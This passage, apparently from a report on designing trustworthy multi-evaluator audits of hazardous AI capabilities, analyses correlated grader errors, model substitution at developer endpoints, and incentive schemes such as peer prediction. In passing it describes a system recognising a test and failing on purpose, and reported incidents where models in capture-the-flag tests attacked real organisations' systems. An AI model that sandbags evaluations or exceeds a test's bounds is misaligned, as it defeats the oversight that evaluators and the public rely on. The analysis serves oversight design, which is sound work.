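The students had not copied one another, since every common failure that Knight and Leveson first analysed involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

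The experiment counted any wrong output as a failure, so programs that failed on the same test may have given different wrong answers, and a voter might have detected some of these disagreements. The programs were also short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, the most experienced programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

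Like the students, seven evaluators who each write their own testing software from the same description of the hazardous-capability test may make the same mistakes. For example, if the description makes it easy to overlook a valid way of solving a task, several of them may mark the same successes as failures.

### Language models that fail together

Many evaluators now use a language model to grade transcripts, and one apparent way to make these graders independent is to choose models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They compared every pair among 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and every pair among 71 models on 14,042 questions from another.

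Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors were also correlated.

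Random guessing is a weak baseline for shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models. Still, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports, using a different measure, that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. It also finds that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

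Kim and colleagues then let the best model from each company act as judge, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. In a hazardous-capability test, a new system more capable than the grading model could therefore score too low. This error would favour the developer, and all seven evaluators would report it if they used the same grading model.

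A majority vote does not remove mistakes that the voters share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the majority often outvoted a model that was right.

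### What seven correlated evaluators are worth

A formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts a correlated panel into an equivalent number of independent members. Suppose the errors of *n* evaluators all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of the *n* scores then has variance

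σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent scores has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Seven evaluators with an error correlation ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Seventy would be equivalent to 1.97.

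Losing independence matters most when the true success rate is near the limit. Suppose the limit is 20%, the true rate is 22%, and a single score has a standard deviation of 1.85 percentage points. The average of seven independent scores will then be 20% or lower about 0.2% of the time. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to about 8%, even without any cheating.

Kohli measured the correlation for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of the people. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. As a panel they were right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli calculates that a panel of independent judges with the same error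 rates would have reached about 94%. Many of the items are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too, so the models would probably share fewer errors on a test with clear pass marks.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a weaker correlation among ten judges that compared pairs of answers. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *RoPoLL* (2026), 13 judges had a correlation of 0.49 on two datasets labelled by people and 0.71 on one labelled by GPT-4. The paper attributes the difference to the GPT-4 labels. If that is correct, evaluators who use different graders may be less independent than they look when all the graders learned from one model's judgements.

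| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit with unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *RoPoLL*, labels by people | 13 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| *RoPoLL*, labels by GPT-4 | 13 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives the ratio of the raw variances only if all the judges' errors have equal variance.

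More importantly, the formula measures shared error, not collusion. If a panel has seven honest members and an effective number of 1.75, a developer who wants 12% on the record still has to corrupt five of them. Seven evaluators with unrelated errors could also all take a bribe from the same person. The effective number shows how strong the evidence is when honest evaluators agree, and a designer needs to know the collusion threshold as well.

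### A pilot of blind judging

Graders may also share a bias towards a famous name. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had three language models answer 58 questions. Seven models then scored the answers, first without being told which model had written them and then with its name shown. No judge scored its own answers, which left 18 pairs of judge and author.

On factual questions, naming the model that wrote an answer made little difference to its score. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT OSS 120B an average of 1.56 points more when told which model had written the answers (p = 0.0033), though this result is based on nine questions. On a smaller set of questions about the computer chip rivalry, GLM 5.1 raised the scores of the Indian model Sarvam M by 7 points (p = 0.0249).

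Pardasani and Singh describe the work as a pilot and leave corrections for multiple comparisons to future research. With 18 pairs, chance alone would produce about one result below p = 0.05 in each category of questions. A standard correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/18, or 0.0028, and neither of the results above would meet it. The paper's formula also subtracts the scores in the wrong order, so a positive gap would mean that revealing the name lowered the score, but the text treats it as an increase. The pilot is a reason to hide names from graders, which takes little effort, but it does not establish how large the bias is.

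Pardasani and Singh propose using commit-reveal to prove that the judge is blind to the answering model's identity. The judge publishes a commitment to its score before the model discloses its identity. This proves the order of the two public steps, but someone could still have told the judge the model's name privately. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that the judge might also recognise the model from its style.

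### One endpoint for everybody

Hiding the developer's name from the graders doesn't stop the developer from knowing who the graders are. If the developer runs the endpoint, as in PeerBench, it can recognise the seven evaluators' accounts and connect them to a weakened copy, while customers get the real system. All seven then measure about 12% and sign the result, even if they have different owners, funding, software and graders.

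Here *m* is seven, so the developer needs no colluders. The error that matters is the same for all seven evaluators, so ρ is 1 and the effective number of evaluators is one. Raising the quorum to 7 of 7 changes nothing. Taking the median, drawing the committee at random or making everyone commit to a score in advance doesn't help either, because these measures protect against dishonest evaluators and all seven are honest.

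In April 2025, Meta released one version of Llama 4 to the public and entered a different one on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The version it entered was experimental and tuned for conversation. Pardasani and Singh cite this case among their reasons for distrusting scores that developers supply. Meta was aiming for a better score, but a developer could also substitute a model to get a worse one.

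Several access arrangements could expose a substitution, each with a gap of its own.

| Arrangement | How it exposes a substituted system | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators buy access as ordinary customers, under names the developer does not know | Their scores differ from those at the official endpoint | It works only after release, and the developer may recognise the tasks |
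| Evaluators receive the weights and publish their hash | All evaluators can confirm that they have the same system | The developer may hand over weakened weights and sell others |
| Evaluators work inside the developer with access to its servers and records | They can trace which weights serve the customers and test those | They depend on the developer to show them every server and record |
| The developer serves its customers from trusted hardware that identifies the weights | Customers can check that the tested weights wrote their replies | Trust moves to the chip maker |

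Secretly buying access is the cheapest of these, and it doesn't require repeating the whole test. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 of the tasks through an ordinary account and raises the alarm if the system solves more than 20. If customers have the real system, which solves 31% of such tasks, the alarm will go off about 99% of the time. If they have the same system as the evaluators, which solves 12%, it will go off less than 1% of the time.

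Safeguards complicate the comparison because the product may refuse dangerous requests that the official endpoint answers for testing, which lowers the customers' score for a legitimate reason. The evaluator could add harmless tasks of similar difficulty and compare the scores on those. This would detect a system weakened on all tasks, but not one that the developer had trained to fail only on dangerous subjects.

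Mixing the arrangements is safer than choosing one. Under the 5-of-7 rule, if at most four evaluators use the developer's endpoint, serving a weakened copy there cannot by itself produce five signatures, so the developer needs at least one colluder. If only two use it, the developer needs three. When the developer serves a weakened copy, the honest evaluators will split into a group that measured 12% and a group that measured 31%. A rule that only waits for five signatures would leave the record blocked, which may suit the developer. The rule should therefore require an investigation whenever the scores differ by route.

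No combination of access routes helps if the system recognises a test and fails on purpose. As long as the tasks looked like a test, the same weights would get the same low score on the evaluators' own machines, at the endpoint and through a customer's account.

### Who could fill seven seats

Three kinds of organisation test the most advanced systems for outsiders. The first is government institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the Singaporean and Korean institutes that ran the joint tests. Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, names the UK institute as a testing partner of OpenAI. The second is small research organisations, mostly non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The third is commercial firms, including the security testing company Irregular and the consultancy Accenture.

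A government institute does not need the developer's fees, but it may have to follow its own government's policy on AI. Research organisations have expertise and a reputation to lose, but they are small and hire from the same circles as the developers. Commercial testers can grow quickly, but their clients are often the companies they test. A panel drawn from all three kinds would be harder to corrupt in one step than seven organisations of the same kind.

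Seven organisations are therefore available, but they may not all be able to run the same test. SecureBio, for example, specialises in biological risks, while Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. A quorum on a hacking test would have to come from the few organisations with the right skills.

#### Irregular: four incidents with one cause

The market for hacking tests was already concentrated in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents the following week, and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular had run the tests for all four companies and has confirmed that the incidents, which had looked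 separate, were a single issue.

The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice target to find hidden text. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation cut off from the internet, but the test machines had a live connection. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that in the OpenAI case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

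Irregular told the developers about the cases in late July, but the public learned of them one company at a time over seven weeks. In August, Irregular declined to give a reporter details about whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Readers therefore couldn't tell that the incidents were one piece of evidence, not four. Constantin argues that four labs separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, whereas one faulty test environment is mainly evidence about its supplier.

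Nobody has suggested that Irregular falsified a score. But a shared environment that can accidentally give four developers' models internet access could also distort those developers' results, through an error, a dishonest employee or an intruder. If five of the seven evaluators hired Irregular to host the hazardous-capability test, an intruder could forge the record with a single break-in. An evaluation record should name both the company that hosted the run and the organisation that signed the score.

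### What developers have promised, and what the law might add

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how its models are trained. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Later that month, the largest US developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

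Such access is the best available answer to the endpoint problem, because an evaluator inside the company can look at more than the endpoint the developer chose. But it does not create a quorum. Amodei's proposal calls for a team and the quoted wording of the Accord calls for an auditor, and neither requires several evaluators to run the same test and agree.

Both companies have since begun carrying out their pledges. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the access covers six METR employees and excludes users' data, legal matters and model architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid METR from publishing its analysis, but it can ask for redactions in categories agreed beforehand. METR may still be able to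 detect a substituted model without access to the architecture, provided it can see which weights the servers load.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It offers them model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge because the assessors do not get an employee's general access.

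OpenAI has given its four assessors different jobs, so each could still forge its own findings without the others' help. Apollo is looking for signs that models might covertly work against their developer, METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Goodfire is analysing models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If METR reported something false about that training run, none of the others would have done the work needed to contradict it.

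The assessors also rely on the same source for information, OpenAI. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, but it depends on employees being willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

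State legislatures have also taken up outside audits, in SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. Such a register could act as the identity authority that Douceur argues is necessary, especially if it also listed each auditor's owners and main clients. To raise the collusion threshold above one, a law would also have to specify how many auditors must run the same test, how each gets access to the system, and what happens when their results differ.

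## What makes a self-interested evaluator report the truth

Separate owners and separate access make it harder to corrupt several evaluators at once, but they don't give any one evaluator a reason to do the work. In the quorum arithmetic, every evaluator was either honest, always running the test and signing what it found, or a colluder that did whatever the attacker wanted. A real evaluator might instead run the test when the fee covers the cost and copy a score when it doesn't. Game theory treats each evaluator as a player that chooses whatever pays best, given what it expects the others to do.

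### Replacing the relay with conversation

In game theory, a mediator is a perfectly honest go-between, such as a relay that privately collects scores from seven evaluators and publishes the median. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) examines when players can reach the same outcome without a mediator, just by sending messages to one another.

They start from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching while all the others keep to theirs. This offers no protection against two players who switch together, so Abraham and colleagues define a stronger version, the (k,t)-robust equilibrium. Their k has nothing to do with the size of a quorum, so the letter g (for gain) replaces it here. A (g,t)-robust equilibrium meets two conditions:

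- Whatever any t players do, the others end up no worse off than if everyone had followed the plan.
- No group of up to g other players can gain by deviating together, even with the help of those t.

The t players may be malicious or broken, or may want something that nobody else understands. The 2006 definition rules out a deviation by the g players even if only one of them profits from it, because a ringleader could threaten or pay the others.

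The 2006 paper gives conditions under which conversation can replace the mediator. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) refines these conditions and proves that weaker ones are not enough in general. The last column of the table applies the conditions to seven evaluators.

| Number of players n | What else the players need | What seven evaluators withstand |
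|---|---|---|
| n > 3g + 3t | Nothing | g + t of at most 2 |
| n > 2g + 3t | A punishment strategy, and knowledge of what the others want | g = 3 alone, t = 2 alone, or one of each |
| n > 2g + 2t | A way to send everyone the same message | g + t of at most 3 |
| n > g + 3t | Cryptography | g = 6 if t = 0, or g = 3 if t = 1 |
| n > g + t | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | g + t of at most 6 |

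The guarantee in the last three rows is approximate, so a deviator might still gain a very small amount. All five rows assume that messages arrive on time. The 2006 paper stated the last two rows as a single condition, n > g + 2t, with cryptography and a punishment strategy.

With g = 0, the first row gives n > 3t, which is the 3f + 1 bound from Byzantine agreement. The second row allows more self-interested players because a threat can deter them. A punishment strategy is an action the remaining players can take that leaves every deviator worse off than if it had cooperated. Under the 5-of-7 rule, for example, the evaluators could threaten to sign nothing, so that nobody collects a fee. Three refusals block a record, so the threat works against up to four deviators. It doesn't work against an evaluator who profits when the record is missing.

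Evaluators without a mediator may also be tempted to stop communicating early. Suppose the final score is split into seven pieces, one per evaluator, and nobody can read it without all seven. An evaluator that learned the score first could profit by trading the developer's shares, so each has a reason to collect the other six pieces and withhold its own. Abraham and colleagues remove this temptation by adding decoy rounds. In every round the evaluators exchange new pieces, which combine into the real score with probability α and into a blank otherwise. Nobody can tell which until the pieces are combined, and if anyone withholds a piece, the others stop for good. Suppose learning the score with everyone else is worth 1, learning it alone is worth 5, and never learning it is worth 0. Withholding a piece is then worth 5α on average, which is no better than cooperating if α is at most 1/5. With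 α at 1/5, the exchange takes five rounds on average. Whoever sets α has to know roughly what the evaluators stand to gain.

The thresholds apply only if the players would already have behaved well with an honest mediator, and for AI tests this condition matters more than any of the thresholds. Suppose every evaluator hopes for more work from the developer and therefore prefers a lower published score. The evaluator with the middle score could then report 0% to the honest relay and pull the median down to the next score. Telling the truth is not an equilibrium even with a perfect relay, so the evaluators have no truthful equilibrium to reproduce by talking among themselves. Abraham and colleagues also concede that their protocols shift trust to other places, such as private channels and the directory of keys. The theorems show that seven evaluators can often do without an honest relay, but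 the evaluators still need a separate incentive to tell the truth.

### Why copying can pay better than testing

Say an evaluator earns $100,000 for a signed score, and running the 500 tasks costs it $40,000. It has also deposited $200,000, which it loses if somebody proves that it signed a score without running the test. If the chance of such proof is 10%, the expected penalty is $20,000. (All these amounts are assumed.)

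| | Fee | Cost of the test | Expected penalty | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test | $100,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Copy a score | $100,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

Copying pays the evaluator more than running the test until the chance of getting caught exceeds 20% or the deposit exceeds $400,000. In general, an evaluator runs the test only if the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the cost of the test.

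That chance depends on how everyone else behaves. Suppose the developer announces its own score and a lazy evaluator signs it without running the test. If the score is true, the signature is correct and an audit has nothing to catch. Suppose also that the developer lies in a share q of its tests, and that audits expose half of the lazy signatures on false scores. The expected penalty is then q × 0.5 × $200,000, which exceeds the $40,000 cost of running the test only if the developer lies more than 40% of the time. If checking deters the developer from lying, q falls towards zero and evaluators no longer have a reason to run the test. Once they stop, lying becomes safe again. A deposit of $2 million would lower the 40% threshold to 4%, but no deposit can lower it to zero.

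Luu and colleagues described this problem for blockchains in 2015 and named it the verifier's dilemma. Computers on a blockchain are supposed to check one another's work, but *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues, 2020) modelled a version of Ethereum in which they received no reward for checking. Checking also took time away from the paid work of adding new blocks. In July 2015, the Bitcoin network briefly split because some miners had built on blocks they had not fully checked.

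*It Takes Two* (2024) raises another objection to relying on penalties. Somebody has to decide whether an evaluator cheated, and a network without a trusted authority can only decide by a vote, so the voters need a reason to be honest too.

A trusted regulator can resolve the dilemma by making sure that false claims keep turning up. It could measure some systems itself and send them to the evaluators with a false score presented as the developer's. If a quarter of all tests were such traps, and signing off on a trap without testing it always cost the evaluator the deposit, the expected penalty for skipping the test would be at least $50,000, and evaluators would do better financially to run it. The evaluators must not be able to recognise the traps, and the regulator has to pay for measuring those systems. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*,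 reject random checks as too wasteful, though they were considering online crowdwork with many small judgements.

### What commit-reveal does about copying

Commit-reveal stops a lazy evaluator from repeating a score that a colleague has disclosed, but it doesn't stop evaluators from agreeing on a score beforehand. Five evaluators could have one of them run the test and tell the others the score. Each then commits to 31% with its own random string, so the five commitments look unrelated. Sharing one run costs each of them $8,000, so if nobody finds out, each makes $92,000 instead of $60,000. The score is still true, but all five signed results come from one measurement. The evaluators could make $100,000 each by not running the test at all and committing to a false score of 12%.

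Lazy evaluators may not even need to talk to each other to report the same result. If the developer has announced 12%, each of them can commit to 12%.

Copying is harder when evaluators must submit more than a score. If each evaluator drew its own tasks and committed to the full transcripts, five evaluators could no longer share one run, and an auditor could repeat some of the tasks. PeerBench's validators, for example, commit to the models' answers. But someone has to do the audit, and a group that wants to forge the record can invent transcripts as well as scores.

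### Paying evaluators to agree

If nobody knows the true score, the obvious way to reward accuracy is to pay evaluators who agree with one another. InfiCoEvalChain does this by paying more for scores close to the median. Such schemes are often called Schelling games, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station because they expected the stranger to think of it too. In a Schelling game for test results, evaluators are meant to settle on the true score in the same way, since each can find it by running the test without talking to the others.

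However, evaluators can also match on any other answer that they all expect. Suppose two evaluators each earn $100,000 if their scores match and nothing otherwise. Each can run the test for $40,000 and report its result, 31%, or skip it and report the 12% that the developer announced. The table shows the first evaluator's profit.

| First evaluator | Second runs the test and reports 31% | Second skips it and reports 12% |
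|---|---|---|
| Runs the test and reports 31% | $60,000 | −$40,000 |
| Skips it and reports 12% | $0 | $100,000 |

The first evaluator does best by telling the truth if the second does, and by reporting 12% if the second reports 12%. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each evaluator earns $40,000 more in the false one. An evaluator expects to earn more by running the test only if it is more than 70% confident that the other will run it too. If x is that confidence, telling the truth earns $100,000x − $40,000 on average and lying earns $100,000(1 − x), and the two are equal at x = 0.7.

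The developer can influence the result by announcing a score early and prominently enough to make it the obvious answer, without corrupting anyone. Evaluators should therefore commit to their scores before the developer publishes its own. They could still report another obvious number, such as the previous model's score.

No payment rule for a single yes-or-no answer solves this problem. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings for two people who each give one such answer about one task. Any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium in which the answers contain no information and both people earn more than they would by being honest.

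### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that use each report to predict somebody else's. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced it for settings such as product reviews, where nobody can check an opinion against the facts.

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, each run the system on the same task. Their results may differ because the system is somewhat erratic. Let the chances be as follows, so that each evaluator sees a success 31% of the time.

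| | B sees a success | B sees a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A sees a success | 25% | 6% |
| A sees a failure | 6% | 63% |

The chance that B has seen a success is 25/31, or about 81%, if A has seen one, and 6/69, or about 9%, if A has seen a failure. The payment system converts A's report into the matching forecast of B's report and pays A according to how good the forecast was. It uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays forecasters most, on average, for stating what they believe. One such rule pays 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecast gave to B's actual report.

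Suppose B is honest and A has seen a success. A earns 0.84 on average by reporting the success and 0.33 by reporting a failure. If A has seen a failure, reporting it earns 0.92 on average and reporting a success earns 0.40. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and Miller and colleagues note that larger payments can also make running the test worth the effort. But if both evaluators skip the test and report a failure on every task, each earns 0.99 per task, while honest evaluators average 0.90 and have to pay for the run. This blind agreement is also an equilibrium, and the one that best suits a developer with a hazardous system.

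The rule also requires whoever sets the payments to know the percentages in the table. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes how to avoid this requirement by either asking the participants for more information or giving each of them many similar tasks.

#### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh use many tasks to distinguish real agreement from blind agreement. Two evaluators who both ran the test should agree more often about the same task than about two different tasks. Two evaluators who always report a failure agree equally often in both cases.

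Suppose evaluators A and B both report on tasks 1, 2 and 3. After they report, a random draw makes task 1 the bonus task. Each earns 1 point if their reports on it agree. The system then compares A's report on task 2 with B's report on task 3, and deducts 1 point from each if those agree. If both always report a failure, each earns 1 − 1 = 0. With the percentages above, honest evaluators agree on the same task 88% of the time and on two different tasks 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57%, of the time, so each earns about 0.31 points per bonus task on average. A lazy evaluator paired with an honest one also earns 0 on average.

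If 400 of the 500 tasks are bonus tasks and a point is worth $400, an honest evaluator receives about $49,200 on average, which covers the $40,000 cost of the run and leaves $9,200. An evaluator who reports the same thing every time receives nothing on average, no matter how many others do the same. This improves on the Schelling game, in which the lazy answer paid the most.

#### What it guarantees against evaluators who deviate together

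For yes-or-no results, the guarantee holds whether evaluators deviate alone or together. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting is the equilibrium that pays everyone the most. Shnayder and colleagues give a simpler proof that no pair of strategies earns more than honesty. Other strategies earn as much only if both evaluators relabel the results in the same way, for example by reporting every success as a failure and every failure as a success. That would turn the developer's 31% into 69%.

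Whether this protects against collusion depends on what counts as a strategy. Shnayder and colleagues assume that evaluators can tell tasks apart only by the result of the run, and that each evaluator sees the tasks in a different random order. Evaluators who read the tasks can easily get around this. Without running anything, A and B could privately agree on 60 tasks to report as successes and report failures on all the rest, so the record would show a 12% success rate. Their reports would always match on the same task and would match on two different tasks about 79% of the time, so each would earn 0.21 points per bonus task. At $400 a point, this comes to about $33,900 with no costs, compared with $9,200 for honest work.

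Paying more than about $1,040 a point would make honesty more profitable than this list. But a list of 250 successes earns about 0.5 points per bonus task, which is more than honest reports earn, whatever the payment per point. Shuffling the tasks wouldn't help, because the two could agree to report a success whenever a task's text has an odd number of words.

Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that people may coordinate on some signal other than the intended one, a weakness Gao and others had pointed out. Gao and others suggest checking a random fraction of the reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if there is any chance, however small, that a trustworthy person is also reporting on each task, then honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the system can't tell who that person is. But when a test is expensive, a small chance that another evaluator is trustworthy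 will hardly make it worth running unless the payments are very large.

Experimental evidence on whether people drift into blind agreement is mixed. Shnayder and colleagues consider the evidence that they do compelling, but cite one study in which blind agreement did not seem to be a problem, perhaps because there were too many possible answers to coordinate on. Seven professional evaluators who know one another could coordinate far more easily than anonymous crowdworkers.

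#### Tests with partial credit

Paying for exact agreement works less well when there are more than two grades. If one teacher gives an essay two points out of five, a colleague is more likely than usual to give it either two or three. The two teachers can then earn more by reporting neighbouring grades as the same grade. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave one another. The condition that makes paying for exact agreement safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more.

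The Correlated Agreement mechanism gives a point for any pair of grades that occur together more often than chance would predict. It guarantees that no strategy earns more than reporting the truth and that skipping the work earns less. Whoever sets the payments has to know which pairs of grades go together, or estimate this from a large number of reports.

Other strategies may still earn the same as telling the truth, which could matter on a hazardous-capability test. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a sufficient condition for honesty to be strictly best: no two grades are positively correlated with exactly the same set of grades. Suppose the grades are solved, partly solved and failed, and that "solved" and "partly solved" are each positively correlated with themselves and with each other, but not with "failed". The mechanism then can't distinguish the two grades.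 An evaluator could mark every solved task as partly solved without earning less, and if only solved tasks count towards the limit, the system would pass.

#### Evaluators with a stake in the score

All these payment rules assume that the evaluator cares only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who wants to send more business to a restaurant, a case that peer prediction does not cover.

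The payments give little protection here. If B is honest, and A runs the test but reports 95 of its 155 successes as failures, A's average earnings fall from 0.31 to 0.12 points per bonus task, a loss of about $30,000 over 400 bonus tasks. The prospect of one more contract from the developer could easily be worth more than that. Regulators can raise the payments, but it may be simpler to stop the developer from choosing who gets the next contract.

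### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to get environmental audits from private firms that they chose and paid themselves. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment to see whether a different arrangement would make the audits more honest, and report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, they changed three things:

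- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their plants by random assignment.
- The auditors' fees came from a central fund instead of from the plants.
- Other technicians went back to some of the plants to repeat the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.

The remaining plants kept the old system, under which the audits were largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were usually higher. The new arrangement made auditors report more truthfully and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely passed. The plants responded by polluting less.

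The reform's random assignment and central payment removed an auditor's reward for a false report, because a grateful plant could no longer offer more work. Back-checks raised the chance of getting caught. Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, so comparing the two groups of plants doesn't show how much each change contributed. A regulator that copied only central payment might get much less of the benefit.

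The old auditors' habit of reporting figures just under the limit also suggests a simple test for AI evaluations. If the limit is 20% and many developers' systems score 18% or 19% while hardly any score 21% or 22%, somebody is probably adjusting the results. The pattern doesn't identify which reports are false, and it could also arise if developers honestly weakened their systems until they passed. But a regulator can use it to decide where to send the back-checkers.

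Back-checks may be harder on an AI system than on a factory. A factory's chimney stays in place, and a technician can measure it without relying on the owner to select it. A back-checker of an AI system needs access to the same weights that the evaluator tested, but the developer may have replaced them since. A developer that runs the endpoint can also serve the same weakened copy to both the evaluator and the back-checker.

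Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat already had a trade of private auditors, whereas only a few organisations can test an AI system for dangerous hacking skills. If only three evaluators were qualified, the developer would have a good idea of who was coming next and could start building friendly relationships with them before the assignment.

Whoever runs the assignment and the fund regains some of the power of a single relay. A corrupt official could send the developer's test to five friendly evaluators and make sure no back-checker repeated their tests. A public randomness beacon could choose both the evaluators and the tests to repeat. The official would then manage only the list of qualified evaluators and the fund.

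## What it costs to buy a quorum

A developer that needs five false signatures might simply pay for them. Suppose a forged record of 12% is worth $50 million to it, because it could then sell the hazardous system without adding safeguards. Suppose also that each evaluator expects to lose an amount L by signing, counting its deposit, its future fees and its reputation. No evaluator will sign for less than L, so a quorum of k costs at least k × L, and bribery does not pay if

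k × L > G,

where G is the developer's gain. With a quorum of five and a gain of $50 million, L must be more than $10 million.

### What each evaluator stands to lose

The evaluator in the earlier examples has much less at stake. It deposits $200,000 and makes $60,000 on an honest test. If it runs ten tests a year and would lose ten years of business if exposed, exposure would cost it $6.2 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, L is $620,000 and five signatures cost $3.1 million, about a sixteenth of the developer's gain. Even a 50% chance would raise the price only to $15.5 million.

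Evaluators also differ in how much they can lose, and the developer will approach the cheapest ones. Suppose the seven values of L, in millions of dollars, are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 30 and 40. The five cheapest signatures cost only $13 million in total, so the average of $11.9 million per evaluator overstates the panel's security. Adding a famous institute to the panel adds little security if the developer can reach a quorum without it. Blocking or equivocation takes only three colluders, and the cheapest three cost $5 million in this example.

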